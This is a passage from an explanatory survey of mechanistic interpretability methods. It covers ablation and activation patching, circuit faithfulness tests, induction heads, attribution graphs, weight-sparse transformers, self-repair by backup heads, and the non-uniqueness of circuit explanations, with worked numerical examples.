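| Replacement for Q | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
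|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.5 | 1 |
| Its mean, 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Its value on a randomly chosen input | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Replacing Q with zero does the least damage by absolute error, but replacing it with its mean does the least by squared error. An experimenter who tried several metrics and replacements but reported only one combination could make Q look more or less important, so it's best to choose both in advance.

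Each replacement also tests something different. Zero ablation removes everything a component contributes, including any constant that later units rely on. Mean ablation keeps the constant and removes only the variation, so it would reveal no role for a unit that outputs 5 on every input. The component may never take the value zero or its mean in normal use. Resampling avoids this problem by using the component's value from another input, but that value can carry information that conflicts with the rest of the current input.

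A common form of activation patching takes replacement values from a closely matched prompt. For the prompt about the war, Shi and colleagues change 1973 to 1901, which removes the need for a number above 73 but keeps the rest of the sentence. The method finds only the components whose values differ between the two prompts. This is a serious limitation in an example from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), where a model has to track whether a variable in some Python code is a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching misses the part of the circuit that copies the name, although the model can't do the task without it.

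### Necessity, sufficiency, minimality and specificity

To test whether a circuit is necessary, one ablates it and checks whether the behaviour breaks down. To test whether it is sufficient, one ablates everything *else* and checks whether the behaviour survives. The second test requires a measure of how closely the circuit reproduces the whole network, which researchers call faithfulness. Shi and colleagues use the average squared difference in score,

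F = average of (s(M) − s(C))²,

where s(M) is the whole network's score on a prompt, s(C) is the circuit's score on the same prompt, and 0 is a perfect match. Suppose that the network scores 4, 3 and 5 on three prompts and the circuit scores 3, 3 and 4. Then F is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67.

Another common measure divides the circuit's average score by the network's average score, which gives 3.33/4, or 83%. This ratio can hide errors that cancel out. A circuit that scored 6, 3 and 3 would have the same average as the network, so it would appear 100% faithful, but its F would be (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or about 2.67.

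The whole network is always sufficient for its own behaviour, so a sufficient circuit is interesting only if it is small. Researchers test whether a circuit is minimal by removing each part in turn and checking that the circuit performs worse without it.

A circuit is specific to a behaviour if ablating it leaves other behaviours intact. Suppose ablating a circuit raises the error rate from 2% to 60% on the task being studied and from 5% to 55% on unrelated tasks. The circuit is necessary for the task, but probably because nearly everything the network does depends on it. Shi and colleagues score each circuit only on its own task, so their tests can't distinguish such a circuit from a specific one.

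All four tests are easiest to interpret when each component contributes independently. Kadem and Zheng point out that this often isn't true in transformers, because other components can compensate for an ablated one or duplicate what it does.

### Testing a connection instead of a component

A motif is a pattern of connections, but ablating a unit affects all the components that receive its output. Edge ablation is more precise because it changes what one component receives from another, while the others still receive the original value. This is straightforward in a transformer because the residual stream is a sum, so the experimenter can subtract the sender's contribution from the receiver's input and add the replacement.

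We can see the difference in the XOR version of the feedforward loop from the section on motifs. Unit A is the sum of the two inputs, B is A − 1 or zero, whichever is larger, and C is A − 2B. When one input is on, A is 1, B is 0 and C is 1. When both are on, A is 2. The table shows the value of C when we run the network with one input on but copy in A's value from the run with both on.

| Where A's new value goes | C | Change in C |
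|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1 | 0 |
| To B and C | 0 | −1 |
| To C only | 2 | +1 |
| To B only, which then affects C | −1 | −2 |

Patching A everywhere lowers C by 1, but a single negative connection from A to C could do the same, so a claim about a loop needs evidence from patching one route at a time. Doing this shows that the direct route raises C by 1 and the route through B lowers it by 2. These effects add up to the total because C adds its inputs, but they might not if C combined them in a more complicated way.

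A transformer is expected to contain such a loop, because its residual stream acts like the skip connections described in the section on motifs. Through it, input tokens can affect later heads both directly and by way of earlier heads, so feedforward loops exist before training starts.

### Comparing a circuit with random ones

Ablating any large part of a network is likely to do damage, so the effect of ablating a circuit means little without a comparison. The usual control is a set of random circuits with the same number of edges. Ideally, these would also come from the same layers and have activations of similar size, since the effect of a change can depend on how much of the network comes after it, and removing a large contribution usually has a larger effect than removing a small one. If the claim is about a motif, a good control would also cut connections of similar strength that belong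 to the same units but not to the motif.

Shi and colleagues made their random circuits by following random paths from the input to the output until they had enough edges to match the real circuit's size. This ensures that signals can get through, but it doesn't match layers or the size of activations. For each test they drew 100 random circuits and asked whether there was good evidence that the real one would beat at least 90% of such circuits. At the usual 5% significance level, the real circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100.

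They also applied three stricter tests, which don't compare the circuit with random ones of the same size:

- *Equivalence.* The circuit and the whole network should each outscore the other on about half the prompts. Shi and colleagues allowed anything between 40% and 60%.
- *Independence.* After ablating the circuit, the remaining network's scores should be statistically unrelated to the original network's scores.
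- *Minimality.* Removing any edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To estimate the effect of irrelevant edges, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those.

They tested six circuits from earlier research. Two belong to small transformers that other researchers had compiled from written programs, so the correct circuits are known. The induction circuit continues repeated text, and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a description of Python code. The last two come from GPT-2 small, an early language model. One is for the task about years. The other identifies indirect objects, so it should predict "Mary" after "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to".

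| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Induction | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Docstring | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Indirect object | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Later year | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The failures are weaker evidence against the circuits than they look, because the equivalence test depends on how often the circuit outscores the network and ignores by how much. A circuit that always scores 0.01 lower than the network fails, while one that scores 5 higher on half the prompts and 5 lower on the other half passes. Passing the equivalence or independence test is also fairly weak evidence, because it means only that the test found no significant problem. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a real problem.

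The minimality failures are easier to interpret. Both circuits contain parts that their tasks don't seem to need. The circuit for predicting later years was about as faithful with half its edges removed, as was the circuit for identifying indirect objects with about 20% removed.

All the circuits did much better when compared with random ones. The two GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits containing 30%. The 90% result is less impressive than it sounds. If a task needs 20 particular edges and we keep each edge with probability 0.9, we keep all 20 with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Most random circuits of that size would therefore fail because they lack an edge the task needs.

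The necessity results depend on the controls and the replacement value. Ablating any of the four trained circuits did more damage than ablating a random circuit from the rest of the network. When the random circuits could include edges from the tested circuit, this was no longer true for the docstring circuit. When values were replaced with those from a matched prompt, ablating the whole model did less damage than ablating either GPT-2 circuit alone. This may be because replacing everything amounts to running the model normally on the other prompt, while replacing only the circuit mixes information from two prompts. The effect disappeared with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from an ablation isn't enough to judge a circuit, especially when the replacement values come from a matched prompt.

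### Induction heads

The induction circuit is the best-known example of a mechanism that needs two components to work together. Olsson and colleagues studied it in 2022 as a possible basis for in-context learning, the ability of language models to pick up a pattern from their input without any change to their weights.

Suppose the text is "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", and the model splits "Dursley" into "Durs" and "ley". A head in an early layer adds information to each token about the token before it, so the stream at "ley" contains the information that "Durs" came before. When the model reaches the second "Durs", a head in a later layer uses this information to attend to "ley", the token that followed the first "Durs", and raises the logit of "ley".

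An attention head has three kinds of input. The current token's query is compared with the keys of earlier tokens to set how much the head attends to each, and the values are what the head copies. In the induction circuit, the early head affects the later head's keys, while the tokens can provide the query and the values directly, so the circuit is a feedforward loop. To test this account, one would replace only what the early head sends to the later head's keys, because ablating the early head altogether could break the behaviour for some other reason. Shi and colleagues ran tests on a small transformer that support the induction circuit as a whole, and they rate it the closest to the ideal of the four trained circuits.

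Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced the connections in a two-layer transformer. They trained it on sequences of ten symbols, in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Each sequence followed one of K sets of probabilities. One way to predict the next symbol is to look at what followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence. In the sequence a, b, a, c, a, b, a, the letter a has been followed by b twice and by c once, so the prediction would be b with probability 2/3 and c with probability 1/3. An induction head that averages over all the earlier matches computes these probabilities.

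To find the circuit, they replaced what one component sends to another with its mean, one edge at a time, and measured how much the prediction changed. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ p × ln(p/q),

where p is the original probability of each symbol and q is its probability after the ablation. If ablating an edge changed the prediction above from 2/3 and 1/3 to 1/2 and 1/2, the divergence would be about 0.057. An edge that makes no difference gets 0.

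They found four circuits, and which one the network used depended on K and on how long it had been trained. When K was high, the network developed the induction circuit. When K was low, it memorised the K sets of probabilities and used the context to work out which one applied. For intermediate values, the induction circuit appeared first and the memorising circuit later replaced it. All these networks had the same architecture, so the available connections could not show which circuit was in use. The first step didn't distinguish the induction circuit from the most accurate memorising one either, because in both the first attention layer looked at the previous symbol.

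Networks restricted to the traced circuits kept much of their performance, although Gibson and colleagues first had to make minor changes to the circuits. The induction circuit differed from the standard description because most of the later head's inputs passed through the first MLP layer, which an induction head doesn't need. The edge ablations described this network more accurately than the standard description would have. But ablating one edge at a time can miss an edge when another compensates for its loss.

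### The Dallas loop

Anthropic's best-known attribution graph contains a feedforward loop between concepts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model identifies the state first or goes straight from Dallas to Austin. In their graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which activate "say Austin" features, but the "Dallas" features also activate the "say Austin" features directly.

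To make the graph, they replaced the model's MLP neurons with 30 million learned features, each active on relatively few inputs and often related to a recognisable concept. The companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), *Circuit Tracing*, defines the strength of an edge from feature s to feature t as

A = a × w,

where a is the activity of s on this prompt and w is the strength of the connection. If one feature with activity 2 has a connection of 1.5 to t, and another with activity 4 has a connection of −0.5, the edges are 3 and −2, and t receives a total of 1. The same edges would be zero on a prompt where the sending features are inactive. A single edge can also combine many routes through attention heads, so it isn't the same thing as a wire.

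The researchers then intervened in the original model. The table shows the main experiments on this prompt and what each one tests.

| Intervention | Result | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weaken, and the model names other state capitals | The total effect of "Dallas" by both routes |
| Inhibit "capital" | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" weaken, but "Texas" hardly changes | A separate input to "say Austin" |
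| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model outputs "Sacramento" | The effect of the middle step |

The last experiment is good evidence that the model uses the middle step. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so the shortcut should still have favoured Austin, but the answer changed to match the new state. The researchers got the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, so this is a form of activation patching. Swaps with places that aren't US states also worked, but some needed a stronger intervention.

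None of these experiments tests the loop, because each changes a whole group of features rather than the shortcut alone. A better test, following the XOR example above, would replace what "Dallas" sends directly to "say Austin" with the equivalent value for Oakland and leave "Texas" unchanged, then do the same for what "Dallas" sends to "Texas". If the first change had no effect, the shortcut would be irrelevant on this prompt and the model would be using a simple chain. If both changes had an effect, one would still need to compare them with changes to similar connections outside the loop.

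The loop also depends on how the researchers drew the graph. They grouped features into "Dallas", "Texas" and so on by hand, though before seeing the results of the interventions. Merging or splitting groups can create or remove triangles, so a count of feedforward loops in the simplified graph would partly measure how they grouped the features.

The interventions were also stronger than ordinary ablation, because they inhibited a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its original value. If a feature contributes 3 to a sum, setting it to zero lowers the total by 3, but multiplying it by −1 lowers the total by 6. Features normally have no negative values, so this never happens in ordinary use.

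Some of the agreement between the graph and the experiments was also inevitable. The method holds everything fixed up to a chosen layer except the features that the researchers change, so the direct effects on features before that layer have to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore consider the effect on the model's output the most important check. The companion paper's experiments also held attention patterns fixed, so changing a feature could not affect them.

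A similar experiment on arithmetic shows how interventions can separate two routes. Given 36 + 59, the model appears to work out the last digit and the approximate size of the answer in parallel. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, so the last digit was wrong but the tens digit was still right. Suppressing features for the approximate size of the inputs did not affect the route for the last digit. These results are evidence that the interventions affected specific parts of a single calculation, which showing that an ablation makes the answer wrong would not establish.

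Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their examples are success cases. Ameisen and colleagues found that two features can have a strong connection even though they are never active together, so looking for loops in the connection strengths w, instead of prompt by prompt, would turn up some that the model never uses.

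### Circuits in networks with few connections

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make circuits easier to find by changing how they trained transformers to predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

They tested the models on 20 simple tasks that required choosing between two possible next tokens. For each task, they gave every node an on-off switch and trained the switches to keep as few nodes as possible while the model still performed the task. They set switched-off nodes to their mean value. The nodes were much smaller than whole heads or layers, and included individual neurons and single channels of the residual stream. At the same level of task performance, the circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in an ordinary, dense transformer that was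 equally good at predicting code.

One of these circuits selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string. In the first layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

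These circuits passed tests of both sufficiency and necessity, but the necessity result is more informative. The search selected nodes that could perform the task with everything else ablated, so the circuits were expected to pass the sufficiency test. Gao and colleagues also let the search adjust the scale and offset of the circuit's final logits, and say it is unclear whether this is justified in general. The search did not select for necessity, yet ablating these few nodes in the intact network severely damaged performance.

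The circuits did less well on a stricter test called causal scrubbing. In this test, a circuit must still work when every irrelevant node is replaced with its value on any other input, and when any two values that supposedly mean the same thing are exchanged. Gao and colleagues found the first requirement much harder to meet than mean ablation. In the XOR example, too, replacing Q with a random value caused twice as much squared error as replacing it with the mean. Gao and colleagues' circuits met the second requirement for only some tasks.

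The most convincing result comes from another circuit, which determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the signal over all the tokens so far and checks whether the average is above a threshold. If the detector gives 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for any other token, two brackets in 80 tokens give an average of 0.025, the same as one bracket in 40. The model should therefore treat a long nested list as flat. Gao and colleagues confirmed that it does, even with the whole network running. They also made it close a flat list twice by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. This reaches the sixth rung of the ladder, because they used the mechanism to predict the results of new experiments. Dense models of similar ability also made the mistake when the list was longer, so the mechanism may not be limited to sparse models.

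These circuits are harder to use as evidence about motifs or loops. The search removed nodes, not edges, so it didn't test each connection separately. Gao and colleagues also count only weights as edges, although information travels along the residual stream and through attention too. Joining 12 nodes into one connected piece takes at least 11 edges, and the circuit has nine, so it works as a whole only because of those other paths. The β1 of the edge list would therefore be a poor measure of how many loops the signals can follow.

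The parts of a small circuit can also have other jobs. The two neurons and the attention channels in the quotation-mark circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the task uses only 9. Some nodes had the same meaning across all the training data, but others didn't. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the individual nonzero weights in weight-sparse models have an understandable role, unlike those in dense models. But a weight can contribute to several circuits in different ways, so removing a weight that is understood on one task may also affect others.

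These results also come from small models and simple tasks. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day per circuit. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, so nobody is likely to train a leading language model this way.

### Scoring methods that find circuits automatically

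Researchers also need benchmarks for algorithms that search for circuits. One approach is to compare the edges an algorithm finds with those of a circuit that people found by hand. Researchers have used the circuits that Shi and colleagues tested in this way, but Shi and colleagues' results show why the comparison can be misleading. If a published circuit has 100 edges and the task needs only 50 of them, an algorithm that finds exactly those 50 would appear to have missed half the circuit.

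Compiled transformers avoid this problem because their correct circuits are known. But they are less realistic, because someone designed them to carry out a tidy program, and an algorithm that works on them might fail on a network that learned its own solution. Weight-sparse models could be a useful middle ground, since they learn from data and Gao and colleagues have released both the models and the circuits they found. However, those circuits also came from a search, so they may not be correct.

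A benchmark can also score a circuit by its faithfulness at a given size, which doesn't require knowing the correct circuit. The score depends on the replacement value, and an algorithm can score well by exploiting the kind of ablation the benchmark uses. Scoring each circuit with a second kind of ablation, which the algorithm didn't use in its search, would make that harder.

Benchmarks for the features in a circuit need random controls as well. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment on sparse autoencoders, a common method for learning features from a network's activity. Autoencoders whose features had barely changed from their random initial values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard benchmarks. A high score on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that the features, or a circuit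 made from them, reflect what the network learned.

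## What if the network compensates, or several circuits fit?

Ablating a component may do little harm because other components compensate, so the component looks useless when it isn't. Ablation may also exaggerate a component's importance because the replacement value disrupts later layers. Better experiments can reduce both problems, but several circuits may still pass the same tests.

### Backup heads

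Researchers first noticed this kind of takeover in GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect objects. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) traced 26 attention heads that help the model predict "Mary" in prompts like the previous section's example, where Mary and John go for a walk and John gives someone an apple. Some heads detect that "John" has already occurred. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it directs three "name-mover" heads away from "John". These heads attend to "Mary" instead and raise its logit.

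Good evidence supported this role. When Wang and colleagues calculated what each name mover would write if it attended to a given name, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The name movers also had the largest direct effects on the network's score, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. But when the team ablated all three at once, the score fell by only 5%.

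Other heads had compensated. Wang and colleagues picked out the eight with the largest direct effects after the ablation and called them backup name movers. Before the ablation, four behaved much like weak name movers, two copied both names about equally, and two favoured the repeated name. Someone relying on ablation alone would have concluded that the three original heads hardly mattered.

"Backup" may be a misleading name for these heads. Rushing and Nanda (2024) report in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that these heads also copy names in ordinary text, when nothing has been ablated. They also start copying names in this task if given the input that the name movers normally read. One explanation is that both groups respond to a signal that the sentence needs a name, and that the name movers' output normally cancels the signal. If so, the backups do the same job as the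 name movers but are usually not needed because the name movers act first.

Another part of the repair comes from two heads that normally *lower* the logit of whichever name they attend to. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), they account for 39% of the repair after the name movers are ablated. The name movers make these heads attend to "Mary" and suppress it, so ablating the name movers weakens the suppression. The name movers therefore raise the logit directly and lower it through the suppressing heads, which is an incoherent feedforward loop like those in the section on motifs. This loop partly explains why ablating the name movers gives a misleading result.

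### How much do later layers repair?

To measure repair, one has to separate two effects of a component. Its direct effect is how much the output changes if we change the component but hold everything after it at its original value. Its total effect, which ordinary ablation measures, also includes the responses of later components. Suppose that a component adds 1 to a logit, but ablating it makes no difference. There are two simple ways this could happen:

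| What later components do | Logit in a normal run | Logit after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the component's contribution | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Replace the contribution if it's missing | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

A component can have a direct effect of 1 on a logit but a total effect of 0 in two cases. Later components may cancel its contribution, in which case the ablation correctly shows that the component makes no net difference to the logit. Or they may replace its contribution only when it's missing, in which case the component contributes to the logit in a normal run but the ablation doesn't show it. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing what the later components contribute before and after the ablation.

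McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, did this for a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport someone plays. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer often then contributed more, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's favourite answer, lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. So real models do what both rows of the table describe, though usually only in part.

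Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads result from dropout, since a network that keeps losing random units during training would benefit from spares. But McGrath and colleagues saw the takeover in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They call the takeover a "motif", meaning an arrangement that turns up in different models and tasks, but they didn't compare its frequency with a null model.

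Rushing and Nanda extended the measurements to single heads and ordinary text. They define self-repair as the actual change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head normally adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several sizes and families, but it varied a lot between tokens. Sometimes it was larger than the head's original contribution, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

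Some of this repair doesn't involve any backup component. Just before a transformer calculates its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's overall size. Ablating a head usually shrinks the stream, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and everything that remains gets larger. If this is the only response, the change in the logit is

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE,

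where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose that the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Then Δlogit is 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, instead of −0.5. A 2% change in scale has repaired nearly 40% of the damage. On average, Rushing and Nanda found that this rescaling made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, although they consider the figure only a rough guide. It is a side effect of the arithmetic, and there is no reason to think that the network learned it as a safeguard.

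Much of the rest of the compensation can come from a few neurons that counteract the head's output in a normal run and do so less once the head is removed. These neurons are hard to remove in advance because they differ from prompt to prompt. In one experiment, no neuron was in the top ten for compensation on more than 16% of the tokens.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that layers also oppose each other without any ablation. They used cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones) to compare what different layers add to the residual stream. In five of the seven model families they tested, neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, while layers further apart had similarities around zero or above. The opposition was absent early in training, so the architecture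 alone doesn't produce it.

They also changed one layer's contribution to check that it causes the next layer's response. The next layer opposed the contribution more strongly when they doubled it and less when they reduced it. When they removed it completely, the next layer often added something in the missing direction. They caution that this last response may be a separate kind of self-repair, since removing a whole layer's contribution puts the model in a state that doesn't occur in normal use. The opposition between layers was absent in two model families, including GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup name movers found there.

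Rushing and Nanda's best defence of ablation is that repair is usually incomplete and that components differ enormously in importance. If one head matters 100 times as much as a typical head and repair hides 70% of its effect, it still appears 30 times as important. Ablation can therefore work when a search only has to separate important components from unimportant ones. This defence doesn't cover components near the borderline, or cases like the name movers, where repair hid nearly all the damage. In those cases one can also ablate the suspected backups, or measure the direct effect by holding later components at their normal values.

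### Damage from the replacement value

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways an ablation can do damage. Deletion removes information the network needs, and only this kind of damage shows that the component was supplying something useful. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so later layers process the input as if it were a different one or receive a combination of signals that did not occur in training.

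Suppose a unit is always either 1 or −1, and the only later unit that uses it squares it. The square is always 1, so the rest of the network gets no information about the input from this unit. But if we set the unit to zero, the square becomes 0 on every input. Mean ablation has the same effect if the unit takes its two values equally often, because its mean is then zero. Replacing the unit with its value on another input changes nothing, because that value also squares to 1. Here zero and mean ablation would suggest a function that the unit doesn't have.

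Li and Janson propose replacing a component with the constant that does the least damage on average:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M with A set to a, M).

Here M is the network, A is the component and L measures how far the altered network's predictions are from the original ones. In the squaring example, a* is 1 or −1 and the damage is zero. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average than a*, because any such replacement is a constant or a random mixture of constants, and a mixture does at least as much damage as the best constant in it. Zero, mean and resample ablation all remove the same information about the input, so Li and Janson attribute any extra damage from these methods to spoofing.

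They tested the method on GPT-2 small's indirect-object task. For the median attention head or MLP layer, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 11% as much as zero ablation. So most of the damage from those common methods didn't come from losing information. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was also closer to the ranking from matched-prompt patching, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation. Matched-prompt patching reduces spoofing too, but someone has to design suitable pairs of prompts.

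The best constant depends on how one measures the error, as the XOR example in the previous section showed. Optimal ablation also doesn't solve self-repair, and might make the problem worse. Later components can respond while the constant is being optimized, so the chosen value tends to be one that lets them compensate. This reduces the risk of giving a component too much credit, but a component with good backups may get even less credit than before.

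Rushing and Nanda suggest the simpler precaution of avoiding zero ablation, which tends to change the size of the residual stream most. In one head they studied, zero ablation could raise the right answer's logit even when the head had been supporting that answer. Other precautions are to freeze the rescaling step or to patch particular paths instead of whole components. However, freezing some parts of a network while altering others puts it in a state that no ordinary input would produce.

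### Patching a direction the network doesn't use

A network may store information in a direction, which is a particular combination of units, instead of in a single unit. Researchers therefore sometimes patch one direction and leave the rest of a component's activity unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can change the network's answer exactly as expected even if the network doesn't normally use that direction.

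To illustrate their explanation, suppose a component's activity consists of two numbers, which are (1, 0) on the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and (−1, 0) on "The Colosseum is in". The first number distinguishes the two prompts, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second number could change the answer to "Paris" if it rose to 1, but it is zero on both prompts. If we patch either number alone from the Eiffel Tower prompt into the Colosseum prompt, the answer stays the same.

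Now suppose that we patch the direction v = (1, 1)/√2, which mixes the two numbers equally. The activity along v is 1/√2 on the Eiffel Tower prompt and −1/√2 on the Colosseum prompt. Patching adds the difference, √2, times v:

(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The second number is now 1, so the model answers "Paris". The patch has opened a route to the answer that neither prompt uses, which makes it look as if v stores the landmark's location. Replacing the whole component would have shown this, because it gives (1, 0) and leaves the answer unchanged.

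This is a practical risk because some methods search for whichever direction has the desired effect when patched. Makelov and colleagues used one of these methods on the indirect-object task and found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to store the positions of the names, although the layer contributes very little to the circuit. They found similar directions for facts. But they also used the method to find a direction for the names' positions that passed further tests of its role, so they don't think researchers should stop patching directions. They recommend additional evidence about the mechanism, and argue that the residual stream is less prone to the problem than the inside of an MLP layer.

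In *A Reply to Makelov et al.* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues object that this definition of an illusion also covers reasonable explanations, and that the examples in real models result from how Makelov's team trained and evaluated the directions. A small example shows how the definition could be too broad. Suppose one unit holds f, another holds −f, and the output is their sum, which is always zero. Patching the unit that holds f from a prompt where f is 1 into a prompt where f is −1 changes the output to 2. In terms of directions, this is the same situation as before, because the sum never varies and the output doesn't depend on the difference. Yet the patched unit does store f and affect the output, and the other unit normally cancels its effect.

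Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that one can describe their cases as cancelling pairs. But by the same argument, almost every MLP layer between two communicating components would contain such a pair, and they consider it implausible that all those layers store the information and then cancel it. The disagreement is partly about what it means for a network to "use" something. In either case, the patch alone shows only that the direction *can* affect the answer.

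### Faithfulness scores that depend on the method

A whole circuit's faithfulness score depends on the researcher's choices as well as on the circuit. According to *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that these scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in how one ablates the rest of the network.

An example that Wang and colleagues use shows how this can happen. A network contains two identical circuits that run in parallel, and it gives the answer "on" if either of them does. To put numbers on it, suppose that each circuit outputs 1 when the right answer is "on" and 0 when it is "off", that the two answers are equally common, and that the network says "on" if the circuits' outputs add up to at least 1. We test the first circuit by ablating the second:

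| Replacement for the second circuit's output | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Zero | 100% |
| Its mean, 0.5 | 100% |
| Its output on a randomly chosen input | 75% |

When the right answer is "off", half the time the random replacement makes the ablated circuit output 1, which makes the network output "on". The first circuit's score drops by a quarter, even though that circuit hasn't changed.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) points out that replacing the examples used to find a circuit with equivalent ones, or adding or removing a few, can also produce a substantially different circuit. It proposes a method that guarantees a degree of stability. This stability is useful, but it doesn't show that the circuit is correct.

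At least some of the variation between circuits matters for claims about what the network does. When *Explanation Multiplicity* varied seven defensible choices in the analysis, the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. In other cases, different circuits may be alternative descriptions of the same mechanism. The paper cites one in which structurally different circuits carried out the same computation.

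### Several circuits and several readings

In the example with two parallel circuits, each circuit gives perfect answers alone under zero ablation, and so do both together. We therefore can't use faithfulness to determine which one the network uses. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because the two are the same size. Neither does looking for components that all the successful circuits share, because the two single circuits have none in common.

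Wang and colleagues devised a test of completeness for this purpose. They remove the same set of components K from the circuit C and from the whole network M, then compare their scores:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|,

where F is the average score. If C contains only the first parallel circuit and K is that circuit, C has nothing left but M still works, so C is incomplete.

The test exposed gaps in the team's own account. The circuit of 26 heads did well on faithfulness, with an average score 0.46 below the network's 3.56. A smaller circuit with no backup or suppressing heads did even better, with a difference of 0.1, but ablating whole classes of heads showed that it was incomplete. The larger circuit passed that check. But when the team searched for sets K that made the two scores differ most, they found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the network's original score.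 The network could evidently do much of the task with components that the circuit left out.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) examined how common such ambiguity is in networks small enough to check every possible explanation. According to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), it found that several circuits generally reproduced the same behaviour and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. The 2026 paper then tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families, using natural-language questions. Alternative circuits were common when a model's answer had low confidence and less common when confidence was high. This suggests that non-uniqueness also occurs outside toy networks, but may be less of a problem for behaviours that a model performs reliably.

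One circuit can have two interpretations. Suppose unit U is on (1) when at least one of two inputs is on, unit V is on when both are, and the output is on when U − V is above 0.5. This network computes XOR. We could read its last step as "U is on and V is off" or as "exactly one of U and V is on". These readings disagree only when V is on and U is off, which never happens.

We can make the two readings disagree by running the network with both inputs on and copying in U's value from a run with both off. Then U − V is −1 and the output is off, as the reading "U is on and V is off" predicts. But someone who preferred the other reading could object that this state doesn't occur in normal use, so it isn't evidence of what the network normally does. We can reject the other reading only if we decide that unnatural states count as evidence.

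A more serious ambiguity arises when researchers can choose how a network's activity corresponds to the steps of an algorithm. In causal abstraction, a researcher proposes an algorithm, maps its variables onto the network's activity, and checks whether changing a variable through the map has the same effect as changing it in the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can match any network to any algorithm. In the paper's experiments, such maps reached perfect scores on the indirect-object task even with language models whose weights were still random.

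If a network's activity is different for every input, a flexible enough map can work out the input from the activity and then calculate the algorithm's variables itself, so it can succeed even if the network doesn't compute them. Restricting the map, for example to single directions, makes the test meaningful again, but it relies on an assumption about how networks store information that the test can't confirm. A useful control is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained network. If the score is just as high there, the trained network's score isn't evidence about what training has produced.

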